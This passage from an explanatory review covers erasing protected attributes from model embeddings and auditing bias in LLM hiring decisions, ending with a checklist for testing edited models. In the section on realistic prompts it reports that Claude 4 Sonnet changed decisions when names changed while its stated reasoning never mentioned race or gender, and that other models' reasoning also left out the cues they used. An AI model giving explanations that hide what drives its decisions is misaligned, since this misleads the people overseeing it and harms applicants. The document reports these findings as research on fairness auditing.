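Fitting the edit on the embeddings that the hospital would release solved this problem. Logistic attackers then scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The neural attacker scored 0.655, compared with 0.740 after LEACE. He and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory. It suggests that a hospital with a fixed collection to share should fit the edit on that collection.

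Two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, gave similar results, although their conditional AUROC was about 0.02 higher with TC-LEACE than with LEACE. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance, but only after exploring the same X-rays. They acknowledge that they tested only one medical pair and only yes-or-no labels, and that they have no nonlinear eraser that works within each diagnosis.

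### How removing the group difference can add information

One defence that He and colleagues tested made conditional leakage worse. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) use a linear regression to predict each embedding from the patient's age, sex and race, then subtract the prediction. This seemed to work well, as the AUROC of a linear model predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507 in one set of embeddings.

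When He and colleagues used the method to remove information about tubes, the conditional AUROC of a neural attacker rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP. With a single yes-or-no attribute, the method amounts to subtracting each group's average. Much of the difference between the averages for patients with and without tubes comes from the diagnosis, so the method also subtracts differences unrelated to tubes.

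As a simplified example, suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, whether or not the patient has a tube. Its average is 0.88 for X-rays with a tube and 0.11 for those without. After the method subtracts each group's average, a patient with a collapsed lung has a value of 0.12 with a tube and 0.89 without one. Both values were 1 before the subtraction, so the method has made the number depend directly on tube status when it didn't before.

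LEACE and TC-LEACE can't do this, because they apply the same formula to every patient without using the record of whether the patient had a tube. Singh and colleagues' mean matching shifts one group's activations onto the other's. It carries the same risk as Weber and colleagues' method if it uses recorded group labels and the groups differ in their task labels.

### The same test on 85 pairs of facial attributes

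He and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA with many pairs of attributes, because a single pair can't show how the effects depend on the strength of the association. They used photographs of 8,142 people, which they had set aside until the main test. They chose 100 pairs in advance, with one attribute as the task and the other as the secret, and 85 pairs had enough images of every combination of the two attributes. The association ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE.

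After LEACE, a linear probe on the fitting data again scored exactly 0.5 for every pair. New linear attackers reached 0.538 to 0.554 on average, depending on the encoder, while neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. Attackers given the task label reached a conditional AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, so LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage above chance in place. These results are stronger evidence than the X-ray results that the leak is general, though features like hair colour only stand in for sensitive attributes.

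The evidence that TC-LEACE protects the task better was weaker. The researchers predicted that it would reduce the loss from comparisons between people with different values of the secret attribute, averaged over all 85 pairs. Across the four encoders, the loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.039. But the researchers had planned twelve tests, and correcting for multiple testing raised the p-values to 0.056–0.109, so the hypothesis failed by their own rule.

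The benefit of TC-LEACE depended on the strength of the association, which the average doesn't show. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can remove two directions instead of one. The theory predicts this pattern, but the breakdown was not planned in advance. Conditional leakage was slightly lower with TC-LEACE in all three groups, so there seems to be little risk in using it when the association is strong. When the association is weak, plain LEACE is simpler and protects the task about as well.

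### Estimating the cost before the edit

An editor can estimate how much LEACE will harm a linear task model without running it. The estimate assumes that the model's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in all four combinations of task label and attribute:

1. Train a linear task model on the unedited embeddings. Measure its AUROC separately among people without the attribute ($A_0$) and with it ($A_1$).
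2. Convert each value into a distance between the average scores for the two task labels, $\Delta_a = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Compute the shift that equal group means will force on the scores of people with the attribute, $\delta = \pi_0 \Delta_0 - \pi_1 \Delta_1$, where $\pi_a$ is the share of each group with the task label.
4. The AUROC for comparing a positive case that has the attribute with a negative case that lacks it will be about $\Phi\big((\Delta_1 + \delta)/\sqrt{2}\big)$. For the opposite combination it will be about $\Phi\big((\Delta_0 - \delta)/\sqrt{2}\big)$.
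5. Weight these two values by how common each kind of pair is, and compare the result with the AUROC for the same pairs before the edit.

If $A_0$ and $A_1$ were both 0.886 in the X-ray data, the estimate for treated collapsed lungs against X-rays with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube would be 0.61, close to the measured value of 0.614. Such pairs make up 39% of all comparisons between a collapsed lung and a healthy one. The estimate for the opposite pairs, an untreated collapsed lung against a tube with no collapsed lung, would improve to 0.98, but these are less than 1% of comparisons, so the gain hardly matters.

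The close match is partly luck. Using the real values, He and colleagues predicted a loss of 0.146 from comparisons across the groups, but the actual loss was 0.128. The formula overestimated the loss because LEACE equalises the means only approximately for new patients. On CelebA, the average error was about 0.003, compared with 0.014 when predicting from the strength of the association alone. The formula greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks and for TC-LEACE, so it is useful only for LEACE followed by a linear model.

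*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) suggests that how quickly removing an attribute reduces task accuracy depends on how strongly the attribute and task are correlated. Kumar, Tan and Sharma repeatedly removed the directions that a probe used to predict the attribute. They began with task classifiers that did not use the attribute, so a good edit should have changed nothing. On artificial text, task accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. The probes had relied partly on task features, which also helped to predict the attribute, so the edits removed task information too. Stopping early could leave a classifier that depended on the attribute more than before.

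Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how much removing each of 24 patient characteristics lowered AUROC for ten X-ray findings, using 230,697 images and six encoders. The strength of the association between characteristic and finding explained about half of the variation in this loss. How easily a probe could detect the characteristic predicted the loss much less well. Sex was the easiest to detect, with a probe AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to detect (0.774), but removing it lowered AUROC for the findings by 0.018, the most of any characteristic.

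Kim and colleagues also removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together, because these had the strongest associations with the findings. The AUROC fell by 0.026, but the gaps in accuracy between women and men and between age groups did not narrow. An edit can therefore reduce a model's performance without making it fairer.

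## Testing the model's decisions in realistic use

Probe results can overstate or understate the bias in a model's decisions. Suppose a hiring model represents gender along two directions, and uses the first to set the score and the second only to choose pronouns. Neutralising the first direction makes the scores fairer, but a probe can still detect gender from the second. In the earlier example with unequal spread, however, a linear probe couldn't detect gender, even though 30% of women and 6% of men met the pass mark.

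A probe's score also depends on the text used to test it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an auditor whose probe gets a perfect AUROC on matched sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". On realistic text, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same probe on the same model gets 0.70. On a sample of a hundred sentences with fewer clues, it gets 0.55, which is statistically no better than guessing.

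Researchers can also test whether the remaining information can change a decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) does this for credit decisions by adding the average difference between two groups' activations to the model's activations, at many layers and strengths, and counting how many decisions flip. A flip shows that later layers respond to this information when it is amplified, but they may not respond to it when the model processes an ordinary application. Finding out how the model treats applicants therefore requires testing it on realistic applications.

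### Bias that appears only in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used 111 real resumes and varied the names and pronouns on each to suggest a Black or White woman or man. Some prompts were simple and contained little besides the resume. More realistic prompts added a company's name and a long description of its culture, copied from the careers pages of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. Some of these also told the model that more than 200 people had applied for ten interviews and that it should accept only about the top 10%.

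Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

With the simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates averaged 2 percentage points or less in all four open models. Adding Meta's details raised the gap to 11.6 points in Mistral Small 24B and 10.3 in Gemma-3 12B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every realistic prompt included an instruction, so the instructions may have reduced the gaps somewhat, but they clearly did not eliminate them.

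Whenever realistic details caused a bias, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements on Meta's page were responsible, but the bias was about as large after they deleted the statements, and its cause remains unknown.

Asking the commercial models for a short explanation before the answer removed most of the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10% requirement. The explanations did not help find the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 resumes when the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also found that every model tested responded to some property of the input that its reasoning left out. An automated search found these properties, including some that a test of race and gender would miss, such as how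 formally an applicant writes.

### What the internal edit achieved

Karvonen and Marks had access to the activations of Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, so they could edit those models. They could only prompt GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude. An employer who pays to use a closed model like these can't edit it either, unless the developer offers such an edit.

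The directions for race and gender came from an existing set of 116 short scenarios, written by a language model, about decisions such as hiring and lending. Names, pronouns or explicit statements showed each person's race and gender. The test used the affine edit described earlier, which moves every activation to the midpoint between the group means along these directions, at every token and in every layer. The edit was built without the real resumes or the company descriptions.

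The table shows the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black candidates.

| Model | Meta: before | Meta: after | General Motors, top 10%: before | General Motors, top 10%: after | College instead of name: before | College instead of name: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
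| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

Karvonen and Marks describe the remaining gaps as typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. The largest remaining gap was for gender in Mistral, where women's lead fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points.

For the last two columns, the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, indicated Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory indicated White ones. A college also signals prestige and region, so the original gap might not be entirely about race. The best evidence that it was about race is that an edit along directions learned from other cues in other texts nearly removed the gap. A control edit along random directions would strengthen this argument.

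The averages make the edit look more consistent than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another with Meta's details, but its average gap was only 0.7. An employer will use one prompt, so only the gap under that prompt matters. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each rate comes from only about 220 decisions. The paper's error bars are probably too narrow, because they don't account for the same resumes appearing under all four instructions. The fall from more than 10 points is much too large to be chance, but the data can't establish that a remaining gap is below 1%.

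Most models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

Interview rates changed more. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral closed because the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, close to the rate for White candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose to 67%, from 59% for Black candidates and 48% for White candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, but in Gemma-3 12B the rate also rose by 8 points for Black candidates, who already had the higher rate. With the General Motors prompt, where the instruction was to select roughly the top 10%, this model's overall rate rose from 59% to 74%.

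The experiment didn't measure how suitable each candidate was, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions, so it can't show whether the edited models still preferred the better applicants. Karvonen and Marks also didn't aim to erase every trace of race and gender. Their results are evidence of fairer interview decisions, but a probe might still detect both attributes.

### Why another race edit failed on a new prompt

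In Nguyen and Tan's experiments, a race subspace learned on running text failed when the applicant's profile was changed to a bulleted list, and Gemma 2B then rejected nearly everyone. Karvonen and Marks's edit, however, worked on real resumes even though its directions came from short synthetic scenarios. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, so the explanations below are conjecture.

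The size of the edit could explain why acceptances collapsed. Nguyen and Tan replaced about a quarter of Gemma's dimensions. They chose dimensions that reproduced its answers to one prompt template, and these dimensions may also have represented the prompt's layout. Karvonen and Marks changed only two directions per layer, and averaging over many scenarios should have removed much of what was specific to any one scenario.

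Bias sometimes survived, possibly because Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token, so later layers could still get information about the name from earlier tokens. Editing every token in every layer prevents most of this.

Model size may also matter. Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, while the other study's models had 12 to 27 billion. Larger models might represent race more consistently across different kinds of text, but neither study tested this.

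Nguyen and Tan's new prompt differed in wording as well as layout. The running text described a university that accepts 1% of applicants and told the model to be very selective, while the list gave an acceptance rate of 20% and told it to consider carefully. This difference in wording may explain part of the failure. Karvonen and Marks did not compare the same resume in two layouts, so their success doesn't show that layout is harmless.

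Finally, the studies measured different things. Suppose that in $n$ pairs of otherwise identical applications, the model accepts only the White candidate in $b$ pairs and only the Black candidate in $c$. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{b + c}{n} .$$

Karvonen and Marks reported the gap, while Nguyen and Tan's BiasScore counts every disagreement. The two measures can differ widely. For GPT-3.5-turbo, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports $b = 953$ and $c = 443$ in 24,024 pairs, which gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White candidates but a disagreement rate of 5.8%. An edit that made $b$ and $c$ equal but not zero would close the gap, although changing the name would still change some decisions.

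Applying both edits to the same model, with the same resumes in two layouts, would test most of these explanations.

### Other outputs, cues and groups

A model that recommends interviews at equal rates across groups may still be biased in its other outputs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,484 resumes. They rewrote each resume twelve times, so that it appeared once for a man and once for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. The models estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. All five estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The job lists contained slightly more management jobs for men, and the assessments described women as warmer and men as more capable and assertive.

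The men's and women's versions of the resumes differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The men's contained words like "decisive" and the women's contained words like "empathetic". To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues varied them independently in 300 resumes, with four models and two roles. The male-coded words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. An edit that neutralises the response to names might therefore leave much of the salary gap in place. An employer would have to decide whether such words are legitimate evidence about an applicant.

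Anonymised resumes still contain other cues to gender and ethnicity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models with resumes for Singapore and found that languages helped the models infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Resumes with cues for Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those with cues for Malay or Indian women. This bias ran in a different direction from the one Karvonen and Marks found. Testing gender and ethnicity only separately could understate the gap between groups defined by both.

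Testing also needs to include groups that the edit does not target. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) covers 29 models and 177 occupations. The models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled candidates, a penalty that an audit of race and gender alone would not detect.

### Why averages over many jobs can hide discrimination

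The best evidence for testing each position separately comes from a study of real applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose algorithms recommend or reject applicants based on how they play a set of online games.

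US guidance compares each group's selection rate $s_g$ with the highest rate of any group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{s_g}{\max_k s_k} .$$

A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. Relative to the White rate, the ratios were 0.91 for Asian and 0.90 for Black applicants, both above the 0.8 threshold.

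Separate tests of each position, however, showed adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%, after correction for the large number of tests. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. Even grouping the positions by type of occupation hid nearly all of this adverse impact.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, explains this with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool recommends 80% of Black and 50% of White warehouse applicants, and 30% of Black and 60% of White finance applicants. If all four groups are the same size, the tool recommends 55% of applicants of each race overall, but the impact ratio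 for Black applicants in finance is 0.5.

This study audited deployed hiring algorithms, not neutralised models, so it provides no evidence about how well internal edits work. The algorithms also assessed applicants through games rather than resumes, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' suitability. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The problem with averaging is arithmetical, though, so it applies equally to an edited language model.

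The researchers could test only positions where at least 30 applicants from a group had reported their race, and about 60% of all applicants had not. Someone testing an edited model doesn't have this limit, because they can create as many counterfactual pairs as they need for even the smallest position.

### An acceptance checklist

Fix the limits for each test before seeing any results, and reject the edit if it exceeds them.

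1. Counterfactual pairs: Run the edited and unedited models on real resumes that differ only in the attribute, and report both the gap and the disagreement. If the model disagrees on 6% of pairs, it takes about 2,300 independent pairs to measure the gap to within one point. Swap names within the same group too, to see how often any change of name alters the decision, and repeat the test with an edit along random directions.
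2. Overall selection rate: Compare each group's rate before and after the edit with the rate when the model sees no names or other clues. Include some clearly stronger and weaker candidates and check that the model still ranks them correctly. An edit that equalises two groups by accepting nearly everyone should fail.
3. Each position and subgroup: Repeat the first two tests for every job, for combinations such as Black women, and for attributes the edit did not target, such as disability and age. Correct for the number of tests, and don't let a good average excuse a bad result for one job.
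4. Indirect cues: Remove the names and vary colleges, languages, hobbies and gendered descriptions one at a time. Decide beforehand which of these may affect the decision.
5. Changed prompts: Keep the edit fixed and change the company description, the layout, the number of places and the form of the answer. Report each prompt separately, and test salary estimates and written assessments if the employer will use them.
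6. Repeat tests after any model update: Fit the directions and neutral values again if the weights have changed, then rerun the whole list. Of the 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, significantly favoured White candidates. Its successor GPT-4o-mini favoured Black candidates by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, so results for one version are a poor guide to the next.
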